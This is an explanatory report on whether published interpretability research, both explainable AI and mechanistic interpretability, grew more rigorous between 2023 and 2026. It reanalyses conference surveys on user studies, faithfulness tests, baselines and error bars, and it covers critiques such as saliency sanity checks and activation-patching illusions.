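# Has published interpretability research become more rigorous? The evidence from 2023 to 2026

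## What did critics ask interpretability papers to report?

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks behave and what goes on inside them. Training automatically sets a network's millions or billions of internal numbers, so nobody, not even its builders, can tell just by looking at them why a given input led to a given output. Since at least 2017, other researchers, many of them in the same field, have asked for better evidence in interpretability papers: comparisons with simpler methods, tests in which the effect should disappear, measures of uncertainty, and failures as well as successes.

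The field has two strands. Explainable AI (XAI), the older and broader one, produces explanations of a model's outputs, often for the people who use them. A typical example is the saliency map, which marks the pixels that supposedly mattered when a model labelled a photograph. Mechanistic interpretability seeks the internal components and computations that produce a behaviour. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined that name in 2020 to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which by then met growing scepticism.

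The boundary between the strands is loose. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four meanings of "mechanistic". The strictest covers only causal mechanisms inside the network, and the loosest covers any interpretability work. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, classify mechanistic interpretability as part of XAI. A rate for "XAI papers" can therefore include or exclude mechanistic papers, so two such rates may not be comparable.

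### One claim and the checks on it

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Attention heads are components that move information from one word position to another. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, and researchers still use it as a test case, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

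Wang and colleagues claimed that a "circuit" of 26 attention heads is mainly responsible for the model's choice of name. In their account, Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, S-Inhibition Heads steer attention away from the repeated name, and Name Mover Heads copy the name that remains. Four other classes of heads assist these three, substitute for them or counteract them.

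To measure how well the model does the task, they subtracted the score it gives to "John" from the score it gives to "Mary". For the whole model, this difference averaged 3.56. Then they switched off every attention head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name repeats. The circuit alone came within 0.46 of the whole model's average, achieving 87% of its performance. This tests faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes.

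A figure like 87% is easier to judge against a **baseline**, a simpler or existing method that authors compare with the new one. Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit that left out two of their seven classes of heads, and its score difference came within 0.1 of the whole model's. On this measure, the naive circuit did at least as well as the full one. The full circuit did better on a test they called completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and checks whether the two still behave alike. They had reason to check this, because when they switched off all the Name Mover Heads, other heads took over the job and the score difference fell by only 5%. When they removed heads at random or a class at a time, the full circuit still behaved much like the model, but the naive one did not.

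A **control** is a condition in which the claimed effect should be absent. If Name Mover Heads copy names, most other heads should not. Wang and colleagues estimated how often a head would put the name it attends to among the model's five most likely next words. The estimate was above 95% for each of the three Name Mover Heads and below 20% for an average head. They also used their explanation to design sentences that would cause the model to make mistakes, by inserting a remark that mentions Mary a second time. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. To test whether any extra sentence would have confused the model, they inserted the same remark about John instead, and the error rate was 0.4%.

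Controls can also show that a method finds things that are not there. Activation patching, a common tool in mechanistic work, replaces a component's activation (the numbers it outputs) with its activation from another input and measures how the model's answer changes. For example, a researcher might run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store one component's activation, then run the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the component's own. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component appears to matter for recalling where landmarks are.

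Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined a finer version of the tool, which changes the activation only along a single direction v. If p_A and p_B are the amounts of v in the activations for inputs A and B, and v has length 1, the rule is:

patched activation for B = activation for B + (p_A − p_B) × v

Suppose that v is an equal mix of two directions. The activation along the first direction differs between the two inputs, but this difference has no effect on later parts of the model. The second direction is dormant, meaning that the activation along it is the same for both inputs, though changing it would affect later parts. The first direction makes p_A − p_B large, so the patch moves the activation along all of v, including the dormant direction, and the answer changes. An observer would conclude that v carries the relevant information,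 although the model never uses v that way when it runs normally.

They found such a direction in GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task, in a layer that Wang and colleagues had judged unimportant. Patching along it reduced the score difference by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% once they removed the unread part. Patching the entire layer slightly raised the difference. When they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction with a stronger effect, which makes it hard to believe that the layer had learned anything about names. The method can work, though, since a direction they found elsewhere in the model kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal.

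An **error bar** shows how much a number would be likely to change if researchers measured it again. Wang and colleagues drew standard deviations on a chart of where certain heads attend, but gave the 87% as a single figure. To interpret an error bar, a reader would also need to know what varied between measurements. They made their sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. An error bar computed over those random fillings would not show how much the figure would change for a sixteenth template, or for a copy of GPT-2 trained from a different random start.

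A **negative result** is a finding that a method failed or that an expected effect was absent. The same paper contains one. Besides removing heads at random, Wang and colleagues searched step by step for the set of heads whose removal would create the largest gap between the circuit and the model. The gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole original score difference. The naive circuit did about equally badly, so the 26 carefully sorted heads had no clear advantage on the hardest test. The paper's introduction states that the circuit fails the most challenging tests, and lists checks the team skipped for lack of time. A reader who counts negative results has to decide whether to include passages like this from successful papers or only papers whose main finding is a failure.

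In a **user study**, people use or judge explanations. Here, researchers could show volunteers the account of the 26 heads and ask them to predict the model's answers to new sentences. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) named this exercise forward simulation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. A comparison group would get no explanation, or a placebo explanation with no useful content. Wang and colleagues ran no such study. Their trick sentences come closest to a test of practical use, but they conceded that someone could have found those sentences without knowing the circuit.

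### The critiques, 2017 to 2026

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished three ways to evaluate an explanation: with real users on real tasks, with lay people on simplified tasks, and with a numerical measure instead of people. They asked researchers to match the evaluation to the claim, and they called human-written explanations an important baseline for studies on real tasks.

In 2018, critics asked for controls. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the map from a trained model with maps from an untrained model with random weights and from a model trained on shuffled labels. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed these checks, and their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that doesn't use a model at all. Language researchers had a similar argument about probes, small classifiers that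 read information out of a model's activations. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, critics faulted probing papers for lacking proper baselines after some probes appeared to extract more from random representations than from trained ones.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) acknowledged pleas for rigour from 2017 and 2018 and asked what habits had let technical faults through. In February 2023, Stephen Casper began a series of posts with *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (scasper, 2023). He asked for benchmarks built on useful tasks, such as finding a fault planted in a model, in place of authors' own sense that an explanation looks right. That November, Makelov and colleagues posted their work on patching and asked for evidence beyond a change in the model's final answer. The argument over their work continued into 2024.

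*Rigor in AI* (2025), which covers AI research in general, asked authors to justify the step from findings to claims. That year, sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many) lost to simple methods in tests, which made comparisons with baselines urgent again. In December, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) called for reported uncertainty and explicit null tests. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Potts described people in his field as used to responses ranging from skepticism to dismissal. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rated four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict, and found that none met all three criteria.

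Researchers objected to several of these demands. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the data, and that guided backpropagation passes on tasks designed to remove that problem. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They blamed the cases found in practice on how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its method, but still credited the work with moving the field forward. Running a recommended control therefore does not by itself settle a paper's case, because specialists may dispute what the control measures.

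Repeated criticism does not prove that nothing improved. New methods need new controls, so a complaint about patching in 2023 does not mean that saliency researchers ignored the complaint of 2018. Practice can also improve in one group while newcomers elsewhere start from scratch. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, and they describe a community that repeated debates language researchers had already held.

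### What would count as change

Showing that papers changed requires checking comparable papers from before and after against the same questions. The two samples should have the same mix of subfields, because a shift in the mix can change the overall rate even when practice within each subfield stays the same. Suppose that in both years 20% of XAI papers and no mechanistic papers include a user study. If mechanistic papers grow from a fifth of the field to half of it, the overall rate falls from 16% to 10%. The venue, coding rules and coder should also stay the same, especially when the coder is a language model, since a newer version might answer differently. Timing also limits which changes a critique could explain, since one posted in December 2025 cannot have shaped papers accepted in 2024.

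A single survey shows how common a practice is at one time. If it finds that few papers have user studies, that share may be double or half what it was five years earlier. A survey that spans two years can show change only if it gives separate figures for each year.

Citations of the critiques are even weaker evidence. They rise as the field grows, critics cite one another, and an author can cite the saliency checks as related work without running any of them. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined why earlier calls had not led to cumulative progress and concluded that the core issue was not awareness. If they are right, citation counts miss the core issue, because they measure awareness at most.

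A new guideline changes what a conference requests, but authors may comply in substance, only in wording, or hardly at all. It helps to distinguish between what conferences request, what authors report doing, and what they did well.

The completed conference checklist in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) shows why a checklist's rules, a paper's answers and the quality of the work need to be judged separately. One question is whether the paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined", or other information on statistical significance. The paper's answer is yes, with the explanation that it gives standard errors and significance where relevant, and confidence intervals on figures that show means. Only a reader who works through the experiments can judge whether those intervals cover the right source of variation for the paper's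 conclusions. Another question is about training and test details. The paper's answer is "not applicable" because no model was trained. But the guidelines reserve that answer for papers without experiments, and this paper has experiments, a mismatch that a count of ticked boxes would miss.

Most large counts measure what authors report in their papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about the claims in conference papers, and they state that they did not use it to judge scientific merit. A rise in such a count could mean either that more authors run a check or that more authors mention one. *Rigor in AI* distinguishes reporting rigour, which concerns what findings authors present and how, from interpretative rigour, which concerns whether the conclusions follow. A paper can include sound error bars on every chart and still claim more than its findings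 support.

Studies that do judge quality need expert readers and many hours per paper, so they tend to be small. They often use a purposive sample, meaning papers picked for their relevance rather than at random. If a critic selects ten well-known circuit papers and finds that eight lack a random-weights control, this shows that prominent papers omit the control, but it doesn't establish that 80% of all circuit papers do, because the critic may have picked those ten for that fault. Comparing purposive samples from two different years is no more reliable as a measure of change, because the way papers were picked may also have changed.

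Then there is the question of whether two readers would code the same paper the same way. Plain percentage agreement flatters the coders when a practice is rare, because two people who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time without reading closely. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In an invented example, two coders read 100 papers and note whether each reports error bars. Each coder says yes to 10 papers, but only 4 papers get a yes from both. Both say no to 84, so observed agreement is 0.88. By chance they would both say yes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.1 and both say no at a rate of 0.9 × 0.9, which adds up to 0.82. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance (0.88 − 0.82) divided by the most that was possible (1 − 0.82),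 or 0.33. If error bars were more common and each coder had said yes to half the papers, the same observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

| Invented example, 100 papers | Rare practice | Common practice |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 4 | 44 |
| Only one says yes | 12 | 12 |
| Both say no | 84 | 44 |
| Observed agreement | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Chance agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.76 |

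Kappa measures consistency only. Two coders who share a misunderstanding will score well.

The 88% in the example is also a real figure. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked their language model by answering a random sample of 25 paper-and-question pairs themselves, and agreed with it on 22 of them (88%). With so few pairs, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 96%. Kappa can't be calculated from the percentage alone, because it also depends on how many of the 25 answers were yes.

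## Did papers at the main machine-learning conferences change between 2023 and 2024?

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is a literature survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, which found little change. In both periods, about 11% of interpretability papers claimed a user study, just over half claimed to test faithfulness, and almost three quarters claimed to compare their work with existing methods. However, the samples are too small to rule out a modest change in either direction, and the survey did not cover random controls, error bars or negative results.

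### How the survey counted papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues used papers from two successive editions of three general machine-learning conferences: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The NeurIPS and ICML editions were from 2023 and 2024. The ICLR editions were from 2024 and 2025, but their papers also date from 2023 and 2024 because authors submit to ICLR in the autumn before the conference.

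They first searched the papers' abstracts for the words "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" and "interpretable". They then used a language model to select the papers that primarily claimed to study the explainability of machine-learning models, which left 617.

This filter depends on how authors describe their own work. Srinivas (2026), one of the survey's co-authors, regards that as a problem with the field's terminology in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, because a paper counts as interpretability research if its authors call it that. The filter would exclude a study of attention heads whose abstract used none of the four words. If authors used "interpretable" more freely in 2024 than in 2023, the sample would change even if they were doing the same kind of research.

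Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. Five of them bear on what critics had asked for. Does the paper claim to

- conduct a user study with real people,
- run experiments to validate the faithfulness of its explanations,
- compare its work with existing interpretability methods,
- propose a new metric for evaluating interpretability claims, or
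- contain a formal mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability?

The question about comparisons is the hardest to interpret. The full question is whether the paper benchmarks against existing methods or introduces an approach completely distinct from existing paradigms, and many papers do both. It is also a less demanding standard than the critics' own. A paper that compares one sparse autoencoder with another gets a "yes" even if its authors never tried a simple classifier on the raw activations.

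### How far to trust the model's answers

The 88% agreement that Moshkovitz and colleagues report is based on only 25 of the survey's roughly 12,000 answers. With 20 questions, that is about one check per question, so the checks give almost no evidence of how well the model recognises user studies in particular.

Mistakes matter most for rare practices. Let s be the share of papers with a user study that the model correctly marks "yes", and f the share of papers without one that it wrongly marks "yes". Then:

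published rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

If s were 90% and f were 5%, a published rate of 11% would mean a true rate of about 7%. If f were 11%, the model's labels would give a rate of 11% even if no paper contained a user study. User studies are fairly easy to spot, so f is probably well below 11%, but 25 checks are too few to confirm this.

Constant error rates are less of a problem for a comparison between years. If s and f stay the same, the published change is the true change multiplied by (s − f). With s at 88% and f at 12%, a true rise of ten points would appear as a rise of 7.6 points. The survey would then understate a real change, but it would show a false one only by chance.

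### What the papers claimed

On average across the six conference editions, 77% of papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, and 11% formally defined what the method was supposed to achieve. About 20% emphasised theory, but when Moshkovitz and colleagues looked more closely, they found that the theory usually addressed issues peripheral to explainability. About 76% of papers claimed to demonstrate a concrete use, such as debugging a model, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 17% to introduce new metrics and 11% to include user studies.

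The published appendix breaks these averages down by conference. It gives only fractions, but the number of papers can be worked out from them. For ICML 2023, the fraction of papers with speech applications is 0.0263, or 1/38, and every other fraction in that column from the third question onwards is a multiple of 1/38, which implies a total of 38 papers. The same reasoning gives the other totals in the table below, which add up to 614, three short of the reported 617. The first two questions, on the type of model or explanation studied, fit larger totals (151 for NeurIPS 2023, for example), so they don't belong in the same comparison.

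| Share of papers | NeurIPS 2023 | NeurIPS 2024 | ICML 2023 | ICML 2024 | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied number of papers | 114 | 126 | 38 | 81 | 92 | 163 |
| User study | 11.4% | 11.1% | 10.5% | 8.6% | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| Faithfulness test | 49.1% | 51.6% | 57.9% | 53.1% | 63.0% | 60.7% |
| Comparison with existing methods | 73.7% | 69.0% | 81.6% | 74.1% | 69.6% | 76.7% |
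| New evaluation metric | 19.3% | 15.9% | 13.2% | 14.8% | 16.3% | 23.9% |
| Formal definition | 7.0% | 7.1% | 15.8% | 9.9% | 14.1% | 11.0% |
| Mainly about mechanistic interpretability | 17.7% | 23.4% | 7.9% | 17.3% | 19.6% | 30.1% |

The headline averages give each column equal weight, so the 38 papers from ICML 2023 count as much as the 163 from ICLR 2025. This hardly matters for most questions, but it does change the results for topics. Moshkovitz and colleagues report averages of 19% for mechanistic interpretability and 18% for feature attribution (methods, including saliency maps, that score how much each part of the input mattered). If every paper counts equally, the figures are 22% and 17%.

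### Comparing the two periods

The comparison below is calculated from the table published by Moshkovitz and colleagues, who do not report the comparison themselves. It combines NeurIPS 2023, ICML 2023 and ICLR 2024 into an earlier set of 244 papers, and the next edition of each conference into a later set of 370.

| Claim in the paper | Earlier set | Later set | Change in points | 95% interval |
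|---|---|---|---|---|
| User study | 27 of 244 (11.1%) | 39 of 370 (10.5%) | −0.5 | −5.6 to +4.5 |
| Faithfulness test | 136 of 244 (55.7%) | 207 of 370 (55.9%) | +0.2 | −7.8 to +8.2 |
| Comparison with existing methods | 179 of 244 (73.4%) | 272 of 370 (73.5%) | +0.2 | −7.0 to +7.3 |
| New evaluation metric | 42 of 244 (17.2%) | 71 of 370 (19.2%) | +2.0 | −4.2 to +8.2 |
| Formal definition | 27 of 244 (11.1%) | 35 of 370 (9.5%) | −1.6 | −6.5 to +3.3 |

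The intervals come from the standard formula for a difference between two proportions, where p₁ and p₂ are the rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of papers:

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

All five intervals include zero, and the changes in the first three practices are about half a percentage point or less. The three missing papers can't alter this. Even if all three belonged to the later set and contained user studies, the share of papers with user studies in that set would be 11.3% instead of 10.5%.

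The data show no visible change and rule out a transformation within one year, but they can't rule out the gradual improvement that a field might realistically make. The interval for user studies is compatible with a fall from 11% to about 5.5%, or half the original rate, and with a rise to nearly 16%. For faithfulness tests and comparisons, the intervals allow a change of seven or eight percentage points in either direction. With samples of this size, the true rate of user studies would have had to rise from 11% to about 19% for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

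The six rates in the user-study row are nearly identical, probably by luck, and could make a reader overconfident about their precision. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe their high-level trends as remarkably stable and point to the small standard deviations across conferences. For user studies, the standard deviation is 1.0 point, but even if every conference had the same true rate, chance alone would normally scatter six groups of this size by about 3.4 points.

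Intervals are useful for judging whether researchers' habits changed, even though the survey tried to include every relevant paper instead of drawing a sample. A slightly different set of authors might have submitted, or a slightly different set of papers might have been accepted. For the surveyed papers alone, the differences are exact apart from coding errors.

The number of user studies rose from 27 to 39, an increase of 44%, but the total number of papers grew at a similar rate. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted accepted main-track papers at five AI conferences. Their figures for the same six editions add up to 7,343 papers in the earlier period and 10,376 in the later one, a rise of 41%. Interpretability papers rose by 52%. The increase in user studies could therefore reflect growth in the field rather than a change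 in research practice.

The mix of conferences also changed, with ICLR supplying 38% of the earlier set and 44% of the later one. ICLR authors claim to test faithfulness more often than NeurIPS authors do. Giving each conference the same weight in both periods turns the tiny rises in faithfulness tests and comparisons into tiny falls, but all three main changes stay below one point.

### More mechanistic papers

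The topics changed more than the practices did. Papers mainly about mechanistic interpretability made up 41 of 243 in the earlier set (16.9%) and 92 of 368 in the later one (25.0%). The totals are slightly smaller because the NeurIPS fractions for this question fit 113 and 124 papers. The share rose by 8.1 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 14.6), and this is the only one of the 18 questions that allow this comparison whose interval excludes zero. The rise appears at all three conferences, but about one of 18 such intervals would exclude zero by chance even if nothing had changed, so the rise is likely but not certain.

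This shift could hide or mimic a change in practice. If mechanistic papers and other papers each keep their own habits, the overall rate still moves by this amount:

change in overall rate = change in mechanistic share × (rate among mechanistic papers − rate among others)

The published table doesn't give separate rates for mechanistic papers, so nobody can calculate the effect from it directly, but the formula limits how large the effect could be. In the extreme case where no mechanistic paper has a user study, 13.3% of other papers in the earlier set would have had one. If that rate had stayed the same, the growth of mechanistic work would have pulled the overall rate down from 11.1% to 10.0%. The actual overall rate was 10.5%, so the rate among other papers would have risen to 14.1%. In this scenario, the topic shift hides an improvement of less than one percentage point.

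The change in topics could have had the opposite effect on faithfulness tests. If mechanistic authors claimed such tests 30 percentage points more often than everyone else, their growing share would have raised the overall rate by 2.4 points with no change in anyone's behaviour. Since the overall rate stayed flat, the rate within the two groups would then have fallen slightly. The change in topics can't be hiding a large improvement across the field, because the groups would have to differ by nearly 100 points to hide a rise of eight.

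Some interpretability papers don't need a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that are claimed to help people such as doctors or developers, not research into how networks work. Wang and colleagues didn't claim that their account of 26 attention heads would help users, so its lack of a user study was not a flaw. As mechanistic work grows, user studies may become relevant to a smaller share of papers, and a constant 11% would then be slightly better than it looks. It would be more informative to calculate the percentage only among papers whose methods are claimed to help people, but the published table doesn't separate them out.

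For a similar reason, it is unclear how many papers needed a faithfulness test. On the second of the two questions with larger totals, about half the papers claimed to study models that are interpretable by construction, meaning that people can read the model's decision rule directly. A separate faithfulness test may be pointless when the model is its own explanation, so some of the 44% of papers without one may not have needed it. Others may claim more transparency than their models have, and a yes-or-no question about claims can't distinguish the two groups.

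### What researchers said about their own projects

Papers might leave out checks that their authors ran, or useful applications might go unpublished. Srinivas explains that the team surveyed researchers and practitioners to find out whether successful uses of explainability were hidden inside companies or in applied fields. The team asked each person about a recent project that used an explainability method.

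Forty-three people responded. Moshkovitz and colleagues left nine of them out of the main results because those nine had used only models that are interpretable by construction, and so did not have to check an explanation against a separate model. The remaining 34 could choose more than one option, and answered as follows.

| How they checked that explanations were correct | Respondents out of 34 |
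|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 15 (44.1%) |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 (38.2%) |
| Used a clear quantitative metric | 12 (35.3%) |
| Conducted a user study | 4 (11.8%) |
| Did not check, but the explanations matched their expectations | 5 (14.7%) |
| Did not check, and were unsure whether they were correct | 3 (8.8%) |

The most popular check is a weak test of faithfulness. An expert can confirm that a highlighted region of a scan makes medical sense, but the model may have relied on something else. The saliency maps that resembled an edge detector's output would also have passed this kind of inspection.

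Respondents cited convenience and popularity more often than rigour when explaining their choice of method. Eighteen of the 34 cited ease of use or good documentation, 16 cited popularity, and 10 said that rigorous research and testing backed the method. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 26 said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. Both can be true, since a rough explanation can suggest a useful idea about the data, but the reported benefits are hard to verify.

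The share with a user study, 4 of 34, is close to the 11% in the conference papers, but this is weak evidence of agreement because the 95% interval around 4 of 34 runs from about 5% to 27%. The survey is also a poor test of whether industry hides its successes, since only six of the 34 respondents worked in industry. Twenty-four of the 34 had used feature attribution and four had used mechanistic methods, so the answers describe a different mix of work from the conference papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people with good experiences may have been more willing to take part. They also ran the survey only once, so it can't show change over time.

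### After 2024

Moshkovitz and colleagues' main series ends too early to show whether the critiques of 2025 had any effect. Its newest papers are from ICLR 2025, which took submissions in autumn 2024. The poor results for sparse autoencoders came out the following year, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* called for null tests in December 2025. The 2023 critiques could have affected the later set of papers, because Makelov and colleagues posted their warning about activation patching in November 2023, after the submission deadlines for the earlier set and before those for the later one. But none of the 20 questions covers whether authors ran the kind of check that Makelov and colleagues recommended.

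Moshkovitz and colleagues also applied the same questions to papers from two 2025 conferences, CVPR for computer vision and ACL for computational linguistics, to see whether the pattern extended beyond the three main venues.

| Share of papers | Average of the six main editions | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User study | 11% | 19.2% | 19.6% |
| Faithfulness test | 56% | 61.5% | 55.4% |
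| Comparison with existing methods | 74% | 65.4% | 64.3% |
| New evaluation metric | 17% | 11.5% | 19.6% |
| Formal definition | 11% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Mainly about mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 7.7% | 26.8% |

They conclude that the main trends are similar, and this is broadly right. Most papers propose methods, and few include user studies or formal definitions. But the rate of user studies is nearly twice as high at CVPR and ACL in 2025. This does not show progress, because there are no figures for either conference in earlier years, and both may always have had more user studies. The ACL column also shows that a conference can have both a large share of mechanistic papers and a relatively high rate of user studies.

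These percentages come from small samples. Moshkovitz and colleagues state that they analysed 79 CVPR papers and 108 ACL papers, but the fractions in the table above fit totals of only 26 and 56. If those totals are right, 5 CVPR papers and 11 ACL papers claimed a user study, and the 95% intervals are about 9% to 38% for CVPR and 11% to 32% for ACL. Authors submitted these papers in late 2024 and early 2025, so they too had little time to respond to that year's criticism.

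No later count appears to use the same 20 questions. The count with the most similar method covers genomics, where biologists use neural networks to predict, for instance, which proteins bind to a stretch of DNA. In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) used a language model to extract details from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025. One of the three researchers then checked its output on 100 randomly chosen papers and agreed with 98% of it. Agreement ranged from 96% to 100% depending on the type of detail. This is a much stronger check than one based on 25 answers spread over 20 questions.

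They found that 86% of the genomics papers used a single interpretability method, with no other for comparison. At the machine-learning conferences, almost three quarters of papers claimed a comparison with existing methods. This is probably because a machine-learning author usually has a new method to promote and needs to show that it beats existing ones, while a genomics author wants an answer about DNA and picks one tool. The genomics figure pools 16 years of papers, so it cannot show a trend. It may also include some irrelevant papers, because one of the search terms was "attention mechanism", which is a standard part of many prediction models whether or not anyone tries to interpret them.

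Other recent reviews don't fill the gap. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of one technique and grades the evidence for particular claims, but explicitly does not rate whole papers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audits ten papers, too few to extend a series. The share of papers with user studies can differ greatly between collections, as the title of *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) suggests, so placing a figure from another collection after the 11% would create a false trend. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's standards as still evolving, but it cites calls for higher standards from 2025 and 2026 as evidence, not measurements of what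 researchers do.

Extending the series to ICML 2025, NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026 would take fairly little work, since the questions are public and a language model reads the papers. Researchers submitted to these conferences during 2025, before the December call for null tests but in some cases late enough to have seen the disappointing sparse-autoencoder results.

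## How often are explanations tested on people, and against what baseline?

Estimates of the share of explainable-AI papers that include a user study range from 0.7% to well over half, depending partly on whether informal studies are counted. Moshkovitz and colleagues found 11% at the main machine-learning conferences, which is towards the lower end. Most of the spread probably comes from how each team chose papers and looked for user studies, so the estimates can't show whether testing on people became more common. Counting user studies also gives little information about their quality. Many researchers compare an explanation with no explanation, which doesn't establish whether the explanation's content helped.

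### The first counts

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argued that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves rather than for users. To support this, they checked a reading list of 23 articles on the website of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. The organisers had asked people to send in related papers, so the list shows what the community considered relevant at the time. It is not a sample of new research, since the oldest article dates from 1991 and several are reviews or position papers.

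Miller and colleagues left out one article, a review of psychological research on explanation. They judged 17 of the other 22 to be about explainable AI, and 14 of those 17 presented a method or model to evaluate. Four of the 14 (29%) used data from human behaviour in the evaluation. The team described its survey as only illustrative, which is fair given a sample of 14 articles.

Ashley Suh and three colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory misreported this result in their own count, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025). They describe the 23 articles as papers from the workshop itself and state that none included any empirical testing. But the appendix by Miller and colleagues lists four on-topic articles that did, including the one that introduced LIME, a popular method for explaining individual predictions. Anyone relying on the later description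 would think that human testing started from zero in 2017 and would see almost any later figure as progress.

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) made a much larger count in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They searched 12 computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for papers whose titles contained words such as "explainable", "explanation" or "interpretable", and found 606. Removing workshop papers, tutorials and papers on other subjects left 361, of which 312 introduced a new explanation method. They then read the main text of each paper and recorded how its authors had evaluated the method.

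One in three of the 312 papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look reasonable and that the authors may have picked for that reason. About one in five included a user study, though the team didn't read appendices and would have missed any user study that appeared only there.

*An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) reports that 22% of papers included user studies and that 23% of the research used domain experts to evaluate explanations. The 23% can't also be a share of all the papers, because evaluations with domain experts are themselves user studies and can't outnumber them. It is presumably a share of the user studies, which would mean that only about 5% of the papers tested explanations on experts.

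The same overview cites two other reviews. In one, 5% of studies had an empirical evaluation. In the other, 59% had only an informal user study and 9% had a thorough evaluation with well-defined metrics, so its rate is high or low depending on whether informal studies are counted.

### Where the 0.7% comes from

Suh and colleagues wanted to cover the whole literature, so they searched Scopus, a large database that includes published papers and preprints, with the help of a research librarian. They first searched titles and abstracts for "XAI", or for words like "explainable" and "interpretable" close to "AI" or "machine learning". This returned 18,254 papers from about the past decade.

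The second search kept only papers whose title or abstract also had "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". That left 253. Three people scored each paper, excluded 16 as off topic, and found a human study in 128 of the remaining 237 (54%). Those 128 are 0.7% of the 18,254 papers from the first search.

The 0.7% is a minimum, because the calculation assumes that none of the other 18,001 papers contained a human study, and the team did not read them. The true rate is probably higher, since a paper can describe a user study in its body without mentioning it in the abstract. The search terms also include neither "study" nor "participant", so the sentence "We conducted a user study with 40 participants" would not match. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, searched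 for both "user study" and "participant" when they collected 97 papers with human evaluations.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 papers include a user study, but only seven of those 110 use one of the listed phrases in the title or abstract. Someone who reads every paper will report 11%, and someone who uses the search will report 0.7%. More generally, if the search finds a fraction c of all user studies, then:

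true rate = reported rate / c

The true rate would be 1.4% if the search found half of the user studies, and 7% if it found a tenth. It would be 11% only if the search found about one in 16.

Other collections suggest that the search missed many papers. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found 220 papers with XAI user studies, compared with the search's 128, even though its coverage ended in July 2022. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607. If all 607 were among the 18,254 papers, the rate would be at least 3.3%. Some probably aren't, because the teams searched in different ways.

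Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search were off by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would include human testing. This is a good defence of the broader claim that most XAI papers have no user study, but it doesn't support the figure in their title.

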